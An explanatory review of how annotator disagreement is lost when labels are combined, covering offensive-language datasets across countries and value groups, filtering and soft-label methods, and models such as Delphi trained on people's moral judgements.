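| **One standard** | Does only one adult sleep here at least five nights a week? | By the agency's written definition, does this child lack adequate care? |

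Suppose 16 out of 20 annotators say there is one adult in the household, but only three say that Leo lacks adequate care. If a program turns "one adult" into "lacks adequate care", that will become Leo's majority label, although 17 people who judged his care thought it was adequate.

This gap has a different source from the one in the experiment. A large dog broke the pet code by definition, but somebody had to decide that having only one adult at home implies "inadequate care". That contested judgement is now in the program, where the annotators can't express a view on it. A person who believes every child needs two adults at home may think the program is right and the 17 annotators are wrong.

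An annotator might instead give the benefit of the doubt to the child. Someone who thinks that overlooking a neglected child is twice as bad as wrongly suspecting a parent would report inadequate care once they thought it 33 per cent likely. We can't tell from the experiment how people would weigh those two mistakes.

The three annotators who thought Leo lacked care may have a different idea of what a child needs, which is worth knowing if the agency asked for their own views. If the agency had instead defined adequate care as having an adult at home whenever the child is there, somebody should check their answers against the file.

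### When a language model does the labelling

No study seems to have directly replicated the 2023 experiment. The closest recent work uses language models as annotators, and some of it finds that they are stricter than people. In a small check of 65 responses in *The Culture Within* (2026), two models judged that about 49 per cent fit a documented cultural norm, compared with 59 per cent for human annotators. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models flagged too many social media posts when given only brief descriptions of the labels, and came closer to human annotators when given a detailed policy.

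Models also differ in how they handle exceptions. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on Korean customer-support conversations, including 36 in which the customer only hinted at a situation covered by an exception. Between 43 and 92 per cent of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model. But Nunes and colleagues found that models, like people, responded to a rule's purpose as well as its wording, even in cases written after the models' training data ended. The models may have done better in that study because the cases stated the relevant facts openly.

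Splitting a judgement into smaller questions doesn't always produce more violations. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. It flagged 30.2 per cent when asked one overall question. When asked separately whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, it flagged 21.8 per cent, close to the 21.7 per cent that people flagged in a smaller set. A comment was flagged only if both answers were yes, whereas in the 2023 experiment one yes out of three was enough. If each question has a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken yes, and the mistakes are independent, both answers will be mistaken only 1 per cent of the time.

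The surrounding instructions also affect judgements. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models were less likely to judge that a rule had been broken when they saw it within a full set of rules than when they saw it alone. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) studied a related but different contrast, between predicting and deciding. They gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified candidates and asked who was likely to be chosen and who should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally 55 percentage points more often, on average, when deciding than when predicting. GPT-5.5 showed almost no difference, or a small one in the opposite direction, depending on whether the instructions told it to pick one candidate.

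A model's labels may also match some people's views better than others'. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 everyday moral rules, and compared the answers with those of 100 Americans. Every model's answers were closest to those of people who had never married and people without children. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

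Developers still build labels from features and fixed rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to score online texts from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording and approval of harm, and then applied cut-offs to label each text safe or unsafe. The researchers set the cut-offs so that a single mildly offensive word wouldn't count, which built some leniency into the labels. Judged by these labels, the four models tested were too quick to flag mild, joking or quoted language. The labels broadly matched human judgements in a sample, but with different cut-offs, some of the models' mistakes would have counted as correct.

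*NoRA* (2026), a test of how models reason about what to do in everyday scenes, records facts and judgements separately. Annotators watched video and listed what they could see, avoiding thick terms such as "rude" and "irresponsible" where a plain description would do. They then listed reasonable next actions and at least one action to avoid, with reasons for and against each. Someone who disagrees with an annotator's judgement can still use the list of facts and see which reasons they reject.

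## Labelling offensive language across countries and value systems

In the experiment with dress codes and pet codes, people gave different answers because the researchers asked them different questions. Annotators can also disagree when they answer the same question. Developers of online comment filters often hire annotators in several countries, ask them whether each comment is offensive, and keep one answer per comment. That answer depends on who the annotators are and how the developer combines their votes.

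### The same comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The countries were grouped into eight regions, such as Latin America, "Arab Culture" (Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), and at least three people in every region rated each comment. Half the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own.

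The researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, and another 40 per cent because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. An ordinary sample of comments would probably cause less disagreement.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) reported that average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in the Sinosphere and Oceania to 1.19 in Arab Culture, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Countries varied more, from below 0.6 in China to above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina. Giving people a definition reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them.

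Even a small difference in average ratings can change a label if a comment is near the cut-off. *D3CODE* prints three comments on which the regions split four to four. One asks whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in Arab Culture, the Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America and North America found it offensive, while most in the other four regions didn't.

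These examples are weaker evidence than the averages, which draw on far more ratings. A region's majority could rest on only three people. Even if every rater, in every region, had a 50 per cent chance of calling a comment offensive, the eight regional majorities would split four to four 27 per cent of the time. The researchers picked the most divided comments from thousands, so chance could have produced some of these splits.

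### What moral values explain

Participants also rated how much they agreed with 36 moral statements. The researchers used these answers to score each person from 1 to 5 on six values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

Care and purity accounted for part of the difference between regions. People rated comments 0.14 points more offensive for each point their care score was above their country's average. The corresponding increase for purity was 0.05 points. Some of this could reflect how people use rating scales, because someone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both questionnaires. But the other four values didn't explain the regional differences in the same way, which suggests that rating habits aren't the full explanation.

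A country's average score for care or purity had no significant effect on ratings once the analysis included how far each person's score was from that average. With only 21 countries, this doesn't rule out a national effect. But differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for regions. Where an annotator lives is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a comment.

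The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The tool's scores were closest to the majority ratings in Latin America and Arab Culture, and furthest from those in the Sinosphere and Oceania.

### One sentence, four labels

Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, made disagreement part of their dataset's design. They recruited people in the United States from four groups: believing Christians, conservatives, liberals and ecologically conscious people. Participants imagined overhearing a remark about a friend who shared their values, and said whether it was offensive. Five people from each group judged every sentence, so each sentence has four labels, one for each group's majority judgement.

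The sentences contain no insults. For each of 212 topics, the researchers wrote six sentences that connect the friend with the topic (for example, by saying the friend approves of it) and six that distance the friend from it. Of the 2,532 sentences they kept, 1,339 were offensive to at least one group, but only 152 were offensive to all four.

This table covers four topics about family life. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of "connecting" sentences that the group found offensive, and the second is the percentage of "distancing" sentences:

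| Topic | Christians | Conservatives | Ecologically conscious | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition of the traditional family | 33 / 0 | 100 / 17 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 83 |
| Same-sex marriage | 100 / 20 | 83 / 33 | 0 / 67 | 0 / 67 |
| Divorce | 83 / 17 | 67 / 17 | 33 / 17 | 17 / 33 |
| Having many children | 0 / 40 | 0 / 80 | 17 / 40 | 0 / 40 |

Conservatives labelled it offensive to say that a friend approves of redefining the traditional family, and liberals didn't, although both groups understood the words. People tended to take offence when a remark connected their friend with something they disliked, or distanced the friend from something they valued. A single label for this remark would have to follow one group's view of the family.

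Language models predicted the labels better when the prompt named the group whose view they had to predict. Wiegand and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses offensive sentences or flags harmless ones. GPT-5 averaged 68.5 when they asked it about "the average person" and 75.0 when they named the group. One randomly chosen annotator from the group scored 81.2 against the group's majority, so people within each group also disagreed.

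The group names describe broader populations than the researchers sampled. For the Christian group, they recruited Latter-day Saints, Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses to avoid people who were Christian only by upbringing. The "Christian" labels may therefore poorly match the judgements of most Catholics.

### How a 70:30 split becomes one label

Suppose a developer hires ten annotators, seven from community A and three from community B. One comment they label is "A mother who divorces has put herself before her children." All seven from A consider this an acceptable opinion, and all three from B find it offensive. The majority label is "not offensive". If the dataset keeps only that label, the comment looks the same as one that all ten considered harmless.

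Suppose the two communities judge 1,000 comments as follows, and everyone votes with their community:

| Comments | Community A | Community B | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| 100 | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| 150 | Not offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
| 50 | Offensive | Not offensive | Offensive |

A model that learns the majority labels perfectly scores 100 per cent against them, and members of A see no mistakes. By B's standard it is 80 per cent accurate, but even that figure overstates how well it works. It misses 60 per cent of the comments B finds offensive (150 of 250), and a third of the comments it does flag are ones B considers harmless.

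If only three annotators were drawn at random from the same population for each comment, B's members would be in the majority about 22 per cent of the time, so the labels on disputed comments would look inconsistent. Without a record of who voted, the developer might take the minority's labels for random mistakes.

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Two men and one woman, all native speakers, labelled the comments in each dialect for sexism. If only the woman considers a comment sexist, the majority label is "not sexist". They kept every individual label, so other researchers can find these cases, but most datasets on sexism in Arabic have kept only the combined labels.

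Majority labels represent some annotators much better than others. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, compared majority labels with individual annotators' labels in three collections of texts labelled for moral themes or human values. The majority's F1 score against individual annotators ranged from 49 to 75 in a collection of tweets. In a collection of arguments, it ranged from 63 to 99, so the majority labels represented one person almost perfectly and another rather poorly.

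Two models with similar scores against the majority labels can also make very different mistakes. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about gender, including religious advice on modesty, even when given the annotators' definition of sexism. Smaller models trained on the labels tended to miss implicit sexism and comments that prescribed how women should behave. If a platform used one of these models to remove comments, its choice of model would affect whose comments were removed.

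A developer can still defend a majority vote, because a platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, and following 70 people rather than 30 will satisfy more of them. But if the developer never sees the split, nobody can consider whether the minority has a stronger claim, for instance because the comments are about them.

### Deleting disputed items as noise

Some researchers remove the items that annotators disagree about before training a model. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, used entropy to find them. Entropy measures how widely the labels on a text are spread. If a share pⱼ of them goes to label *j*, then

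entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

The result is zero if all the labels are the same, and highest if they are spread evenly. One of the tweets says that Freddie Gray, who was unarmed, died after police beat him. Annotators gave this tweet ten labels: two each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Four of the shares are therefore 0.2 and two are 0.1:

entropy = 4 × 0.2 × 2.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 2.52

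The 7:3 vote on the comment about divorce has an entropy of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1 for two labels. A filter that removes the most disputed comments would probably remove this one.

Mokhberian and colleagues deleted the texts with the highest entropy from three datasets and compared the results with deleting texts at random. Accuracy improved for tweets, barely improved for Reddit comments and didn't improve for news articles. The improvement for tweets is hard to interpret because the researchers deleted the disputed texts before choosing the test set, which made the test easier too. A fairer comparison would have tested every model on the same unfiltered texts.

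Entropy can also be high when nobody disagrees. Annotators could give a tweet several labels, so two people who both ticked "harm" and "cheating" agreed completely, but the formula gives an entropy of 1.

A second method in the same study deletes individual labels instead of whole texts. It removes a label if the text is more similar to texts with a different label than to texts with the same label. This improved accuracy on all three datasets. But it would tend to remove a small community's labels, because most of the similar texts would have the majority's label.

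### Carelessness or a shared view

Entropy filtering is useful if the dissenting labels are mistakes. Suppose a comment is an ordinary request for more information, and all ten annotators consider it harmless, but three click the wrong button. The entropy is again 0.88, and deleting the comment loses little.

Deleting the disputed comments in the table would remove the 200 on which A and B disagree, which have an entropy of 0.88, and leave the 800 on which they agree, which have an entropy of 0. A model could then score 100 per cent by both communities' standards. But users will still post comments like the deleted 200, and the test won't measure how the model classifies them.

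The developer needs to know who dissented to tell the two situations apart. If three of ten people click the wrong button at random on each of two comments, there is a 1 in 120 chance that it is the same three people both times. If the same three people keep dissenting, and only on comments about divorce, they probably share a view. Asking them to label the same comments again would also help, because a careless annotator is likely to change some answers. As with the comment about the housing queue, whether a consistent dissenter is wrong depends on whether the developer set a written standard or asked for personal opinions.

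Checks meant to catch careless annotators can also remove sincere views. Davani and colleagues excluded anyone who rated any of five plainly harmless test comments as offensive, which seems reasonable. But they also excluded people who gave similar answers to every comment, and someone who is rarely offended might honestly answer that way.

Wiegand and colleagues admitted only people who rated themselves at least 3 out of 5 for how easily they take offence. In early trials, many participants had marked almost nothing as offensive, and some explained that they were resistant to such language. The screening suited the researchers' need for people who would react to the sentences, but it means the dataset can't show how common offence is among conservatives or liberals in general.

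Mokhberian and colleagues recognise the danger of removing one group's data. They suggest balancing deletions across demographic groups or giving priority to keeping labels from minorities. They also urge dataset creators to publish individual labels, because without them nobody can calculate entropy or find out whose labels a filter would delete.

### Training on the spread of labels

A developer can instead train the model on the proportion of annotators who chose each answer, which researchers call a soft label. For the comment about divorce, the target is 0.3 instead of "not offensive". If *q* is the probability the model gives to "offensive", training tries to reduce

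loss = −[0.3 × ln q + 0.7 × ln(1 − q)]

This is lowest when *q* is 0.3. With the majority label, the loss is −ln(1 − q), which pushes *q* towards zero.

If the platform removes only comments that score above 0.5, this one stays up under either method. The new number could make a difference if the platform set a lower threshold or sent comments that score between 0.25 and 0.75 to a human moderator. But the platform can't tell from a score of 0.3 whether a united minority objects to the comment or disagreement is scattered through the whole population.

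Bazaid and Zubiaga recently found that soft labels brought the smaller models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The overall score stayed much the same.

Falk and Lapesa trained RoBERTa, an older language model, with both kinds of label. With soft labels, its uncertainty corresponded better to human disagreement in all three collections. Soft labels also raised the F1 score for the 20% of annotators whom the model matched worst from 51.9 to 52.6 on the arguments and from 54.0 to 54.7 on the tweets, but lowered it from 66.5 to 62.0 on the Reddit comments. Falk and Lapesa conclude that training on disagreement makes models fairer, but these figures only weakly support that.

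### Predicting each annotator

Another method keeps track of who gave each label. The model processes a comment once, then predicts each annotator's label separately. For the comment about divorce, it might predict that seven annotators would answer "not offensive" and three "offensive", and the developer can see which ones. This method needs many labels from each person. Participants in *D3CODE* rated only 40 comments each, which is probably too few to learn an individual's views.

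A developer with less data can group annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups them by how much their labels agree, so it doesn't have to assume that people of the same age or religion think alike.

A model that predicts each person's labels may still be poor at predicting where people will disagree. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of finding disputed labels, using arguments that four people had labelled for the values behind them. Models that predicted each person's labels, which were then compared for differences, reached an F1 score of at most 36. Models trained to predict disagreement directly scored up to 80. One reason may be that small errors add up. If a model predicts each of four people correctly 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 52 per cent of the time.

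Homayounirad and colleagues report that random guessing scored 51, better than the models of individuals. I doubt that comparison. Only about 10 to 26 per cent of the labels for each value were disputed, so random guessing should score well below 51. The models that predicted disagreement directly also had an advantage, because the researchers balanced those models' training data with paraphrased examples. In the Arabic study, too, neither soft labels nor models of individual annotators could reliably identify contested comments.

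### Choosing a jury

"Jury learning", a method from 2022, also predicts individual annotators' answers, but lets the developer choose whose answers count. For a comment about divorced mothers, the developer might want a panel that includes divorced parents. The model then combines the panel members' predicted answers.

The comment stays up if the panel has seven jurors from A and three from B, but the platform removes it if the panel has four from A and six from B, even though nobody has changed their mind. Choosing the panel's composition is therefore a value judgement. The developer has to state that choice, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the composition depends on who happened to take the labelling job. This doesn't settle whether a live system should use several panels for different users.

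According to *Beyond Majority Voting*, jury learning needs annotators' personal details, including race, political affiliation, religiosity and whether they have children. Collecting such information can put people at risk, but a jury can't include a group that the dataset doesn't identify. Davani and colleagues didn't ask about sexual orientation, and they set recruitment quotas only for men and women because identifying as non-binary is unsafe for annotators in many countries.

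### Disagreement within groups

Choosing jurors by group also assumes that members of a group share some judgements. Davani and colleagues tested this by dividing each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest regional ratio, 1.36, while the Sinosphere had 1.00. But agreement within the regions was very low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

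Grouping people by their moral values wasn't consistently better. The researchers formed six such groups, with results ranging from 0.75 to 1.46. The group with the lowest result agreed least with the moral statements, and its members apparently had little else in common.

Careful recruitment can make a group look more uniform than it is. Bazaid and Zubiaga first accepted anyone living in the right country, but some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to have been born in the country, hold its nationality and live there. This makes annotators more likely to understand local usage, but it excludes immigrants, who also read and write comments. The final nine annotators were all between 20 and 31, so the dataset can't show, for example, how many older Moroccans would disagree with the Moroccan labels.

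Separate labels for each region would also leave some minorities outvoted. If most people in a region see nothing wrong with contempt for single mothers, the majority will label it harmless, and single mothers there will be no better protected than under a worldwide vote. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised people within that culture. They don't treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's, or assume that platforms should moderate a group's comments differently because its members take offence more or less often.

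## Models trained on people's moral judgements

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published work on models trained on large collections of moral judgements. The models were meant to judge whether somebody has done something wrong, which is a much wider question than whether a remark is offensive, the only thing a comment filter has to judge. The researchers put one of them, Delphi, online for anyone to question. Developers build today's chatbots differently, but people ask those for moral advice too.

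### How forum votes became labels

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected 32,766 stories from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users give their verdict as an abbreviation, such as "YTA" if they blame the story's author. A program searched the direct replies for these abbreviations and found 626,714 judgements. In a sample of the stories, 54 per cent of judgements blamed someone other than the author, 30 per cent blamed the author, 9 per cent blamed nobody and 5 per cent blamed everybody. The rest were requests for more information.

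These judges were users who read a story and chose to reply. Nobody recruited them or gave them a standard to apply, and a typical story had about eight judgements. In one story, the author had shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, which a friend thought was rude. All seven people who voted blamed the salesperson.

Lourie and colleagues kept the number of votes for each verdict. Because there were few voters, the majority can easily differ from the forum's general view, and a model that correctly predicted that view would then be marked wrong.

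The researchers allowed for this when they estimated the best score any model could reach. Their estimate was an F1 score of about 71 out of 100, averaged over the five verdicts. People scored 49 and the best models about 30.

They also changed how a model expresses doubt. An ordinary model that gives "the author is wrong" a probability of 0.5 may expect the forum to split evenly, or it may expect agreement without being able to predict the verdict. The modified model produces a positive number αⱼ for each verdict *j*, and its estimate of the share of users who would choose that verdict is

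αⱼ / Σ αₖ

The estimate is more certain when the model's outputs have a larger total. With two possible verdicts, outputs of 1 and 1 mean that every split is equally likely, while outputs of 50 and 50 mean that the forum is probably close to evenly divided. Both give an estimate of one half, but only the second would justify telling someone that their question is controversial.

### The judgements behind Delphi

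*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples. These examples are based on a much smaller number of human judgements. About 87 per cent of them come from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry 101, for which paid crowd workers read about everyday situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5 a.m. Jiang and colleagues made an average of about five examples from each rule by separating judgements from actions, adding details of the situations, rephrasing actions as questions, and reversing rules to make statements that Delphi should reject.

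Galarnyk and colleagues point out that most of those rules had only one annotator. A majority label at least comes from a vote, and the vote counts could be published. If a single worker wrote that it's wrong to miss a sister's wedding, nobody can tell from the dataset how many others would agree.

Some labels recorded only whether an action followed a given norm. For Moral Stories, another of Delphi's sources, workers received a norm and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it. In the training data, the first action has the label "good" and the second has the label "bad", whether or not the worker accepted the norm.

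Delphi often responded sensibly to small changes in a description. It labelled ignoring a phone call from your parents "rude", but ignoring one from parents who had abandoned you "okay". However, it also labelled genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, and practising the drums "okay" at 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Hardly anyone would defend these answers, so they are errors even for a model meant only to describe people's opinions.

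### What 92.8 per cent accuracy meant

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. Their detailed results, in per cent, are less one-sided:

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | GPT-3, shown none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 |
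| The same, with "good" and "discretionary" merged | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 |
| Crowd workers accept its judgement of a situation | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Crowd workers accept its reply to a moral statement | 94.3 | 81.6 | – |
| Overall figure | 92.8 | 82.8 | 60.2 |

Delphi's overall accuracy figure matches the average of the two crowd-worker scores. In those scores, an answer counted as accurate if at least two of three workers judged it plausible. A worker could find an answer plausible without agreeing with it, so two opposite answers to a divisive question might both have passed.

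The 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 comes from a different test, which compared its answers with the labels. The fairer comparison uses the 82.8 per cent GPT-3 scored after seeing 30 examples. Delphi still scored higher, but by 10 points instead of 33.

Merging "good" with "discretionary" (up to the person) also hides a kind of disagreement that matters for families. One community may think it good to stay married for the children's sake, while another thinks the couple should decide for themselves. A model that gave the second community the first community's answer would still score as correct on the merged measure.

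### "Populism without democracy"

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) responds to the first version of the Delphi paper. It accepts that a collection of moral judgements can be useful for describing what people think. But it argues that a model that returns "it's wrong" for a new situation has started to prescribe, because a moral judgement is a claim about how someone ought to act.

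Talat and colleagues also object to treating the typical answer as the right one. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to guess an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Those guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but Talat and colleagues argue that no comparable test can settle a moral question. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice.

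Societies have changed their moral views, including those on slavery and homosexuality, through public argument in which people could challenge the majority's view and try to win others over. Talat and colleagues call deriving norms from a collection of existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or reply. The crowd workers never learned which new verdicts their answers would help produce, and no person or organisation has to defend those verdicts as its own.

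Jiang and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions by country since 1981 without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the most common opinion would need a further argument, which they say they don't make. They also say that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

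The best argument for their project is that leaving morality out of a system doesn't make it neutral. Without any moral training, GPT-3 rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as "good". Programs that screen job applications already make decisions with moral consequences, and critics can inspect an explicit collection of judgements. Talat and colleagues would rather make such systems safe the way a seat belt makes a car safe, without having the machine reason about morality. That works for many tools, but a chatbot asked about a family quarrel has to reply, even if only to decline.

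### When people want advice

The comparison with a survey works better for Scruples than for Delphi. The World Values Survey reports what share of people in a country hold a view, but Delphi's answers, such as "it's wrong", didn't show who held that view or how many disagreed. Suppose a mother asks Delphi whether it is wrong to leave her husband. She can decide whether the answer matters to her if she reads it as an estimate of what American crowd workers would say, but if she reads it as advice, she has no reasons to assess and nobody to question about it.

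Even a clearly labelled description of other people's judgements can change what someone thinks. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from r/AmItheAsshole and asked for a verdict and how confident they were in it. Some participants then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, with no arguments, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again. The share of responses that weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident, was 5.3 per cent in the control group and 15.9 per cent among those who had seen how the forum split. Among people who could still become more confident, 8.6 per cent of the control group did so, compared with 25.9 per cent of those who had seen the split.

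Jiang and colleagues wrote that it is possible to report common moral beliefs without intending or causing any influence on people's own. The experiment is evidence that such reports do influence people, at least for everyday dilemmas. Learning that most people disagree with you can be a good reason to think again, so being influenced isn't necessarily a mistake. But these participants knew whose opinions they were seeing and how divided the forum was, and Delphi's users didn't.

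The researchers also sometimes used Delphi for more than description. In one experiment, a language model wrote five possible next sentences for a story, and the program usually kept the one that Delphi rated most acceptable. If Delphi had given a character's divorce a low rating, readers would probably not have seen that version of the story.

Delphi's researchers also modified the judgements it had learned from the recorded opinions. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that social media users began posting its flawed answers almost immediately. The researchers then stated more clearly that the website was a research demonstration, and updated the software to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. They also tested whether Delphi agreed that 213 kinds of people, such as women or homeless people, have each of 38 human rights, and counted every disagreement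 as bias. New training data, chosen to cover questions about gender, race and other identities, cut the disagreement rate from 1.30 to 0.68 per cent.

Few people would object to that correction, but if Delphi only describes opinion, an answer that accurately reports a common prejudice is correct. It is an error only by the standard of equal rights, which Jiang and colleagues chose. They acknowledge using such standards in their evaluation and say that representing every viewpoint at once is impossible. Their answer to Talat and colleagues therefore holds for what they intended, but not for a system that steers other programs or gives verdicts to people who want guidance.

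### Human and model verdicts on the same dilemmas

Most language models now learn from far more text than any set of moral judgements contains, so researchers have to question them to find out which judgements they reproduce. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of ten models with those of r/AmItheAsshole users on 1,618 dilemmas posted in the second half of 2024. Because the models had probably seen many of the forum's posts in training, the researchers rewrote the stories to remove signs of the forum and kept only the 7 per cent that a language model never flagged as resembling forum posts.

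In one dilemma, the writer's brother wants help paying for graduate school. The writer can afford it but has two children. One possible answer is that the writer has a greater obligation to the children and may refuse. Another is that family comes first, so the writer should pay. Both answers are based on family duty, but they differ on which relatives have the stronger claim.

The researchers asked each model about a dilemma once for every human verdict on it, then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that judged the behaviour acceptable. If 55 per cent of people and 85 per cent of a model's answers call a refusal acceptable, the gap is 0.30. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that mixed answers from different models. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and sex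 didn't close the gap.

The gap was small when people agreed and larger the more they disagreed, reaching about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most divided dilemmas. Some of this increase comes from how the gap is measured. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of at most 0.1 where nine in ten people agree, but at least 0.4 where the split is between 50:50 and 60:40. The GPT models had a smaller gap than that on divided dilemmas, though their answers were still much more one-sided than people's.

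The reasons differed too. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the human answers to each dilemma came from about 32 different people, and one person asked 32 times would also repeat themselves. But a popular chatbot advises many people, so the reasons it gives most often reach far more of them than any one person's would.

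Russo and colleagues also gave the models sets of values to consider, drawn from those that people often mentioned on the same topic. This improved the match with people by 64 per cent. Those people were users of one Reddit forum, so a community with different views of family duty might not consider the closer match an improvement.

### Whose norms the models match

That forum and others like it have had a large influence on this research. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 datasets and traced most of them back to three: Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS. All three rely mainly on Reddit and crowd workers, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young North American men. Two tests can therefore look independent even though much of their material comes from the same sources.

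Delphi's answers fit this background. When Fraser and colleagues tested it with adapted versions of standard morality questionnaires, its answers gave more importance to personal autonomy than to religion or community, a pattern other researchers have found among younger Americans. Of five moral foundations, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty to one's group, including family, ranked lowest. The ranking is rough because Delphi's answers agreed with almost every statement on part of the questionnaire, so the researchers had to rank the foundations by how consistently its answers rejected mildly opposing versions of the statements.

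Galarnyk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 11 models with 100 Americans. Besides matching unmarried and childless people best, nine of the models were closest to people aged 18 to 29. Young adults are less likely to be married or have children, so these may not be separate findings. Eight of the 11 models were closest to people earning between $75,000 and $100,000, but the other three were closest to those earning under $30,000. The wording of the task also affected the results. When the researchers added descriptions of the answer options, one small model's average distance from people's answers to one set of rules rose from 0.77 to 2.56, on a scale from 0 to 4.

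These studies don't test what models assume about families. A model could match childless people's views on borrowing money and still treat married parents as the norm. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether language models judge households differently based on family form. A researcher could do this by giving a model the same story about a tired parent and a missed school meeting, changing only whether the parent is married, cohabiting, divorced or in a same-sex couple, and checking whether the verdict changes.

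### Training that favours one side

A chatbot's usual answer matters less if users can ask for another point of view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether further training can take away that option. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two answers represent opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three language models to favour one end, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics left out of the training.

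The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions, and the effect was about as strong on the topics they hadn't trained on. A model trained towards individualism on other topics would also tend to give individualist answers about families.

A formula for one common training method shows how a slight preference can become a nearly uniform answer. Training gives each answer a reward, often based on annotators' preferences. If every answer on one side earns Δ more than every answer on the other, then in theory

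new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ)

where β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to advise a daughter to take a job abroad or to stay near her ageing parents, and advice to go earns 0.1 more. With β = 10, it recommends going 73 per cent of the time. With β = 50, the figure is 99.3 per cent.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when asked. At first they could answer from either point of view when instructed, but later they chose the favoured answer whatever the instruction. Usually they could no longer identify which answer belonged to the opposing view, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss. The decline also occurred, but later, when the models had to answer in their own words.

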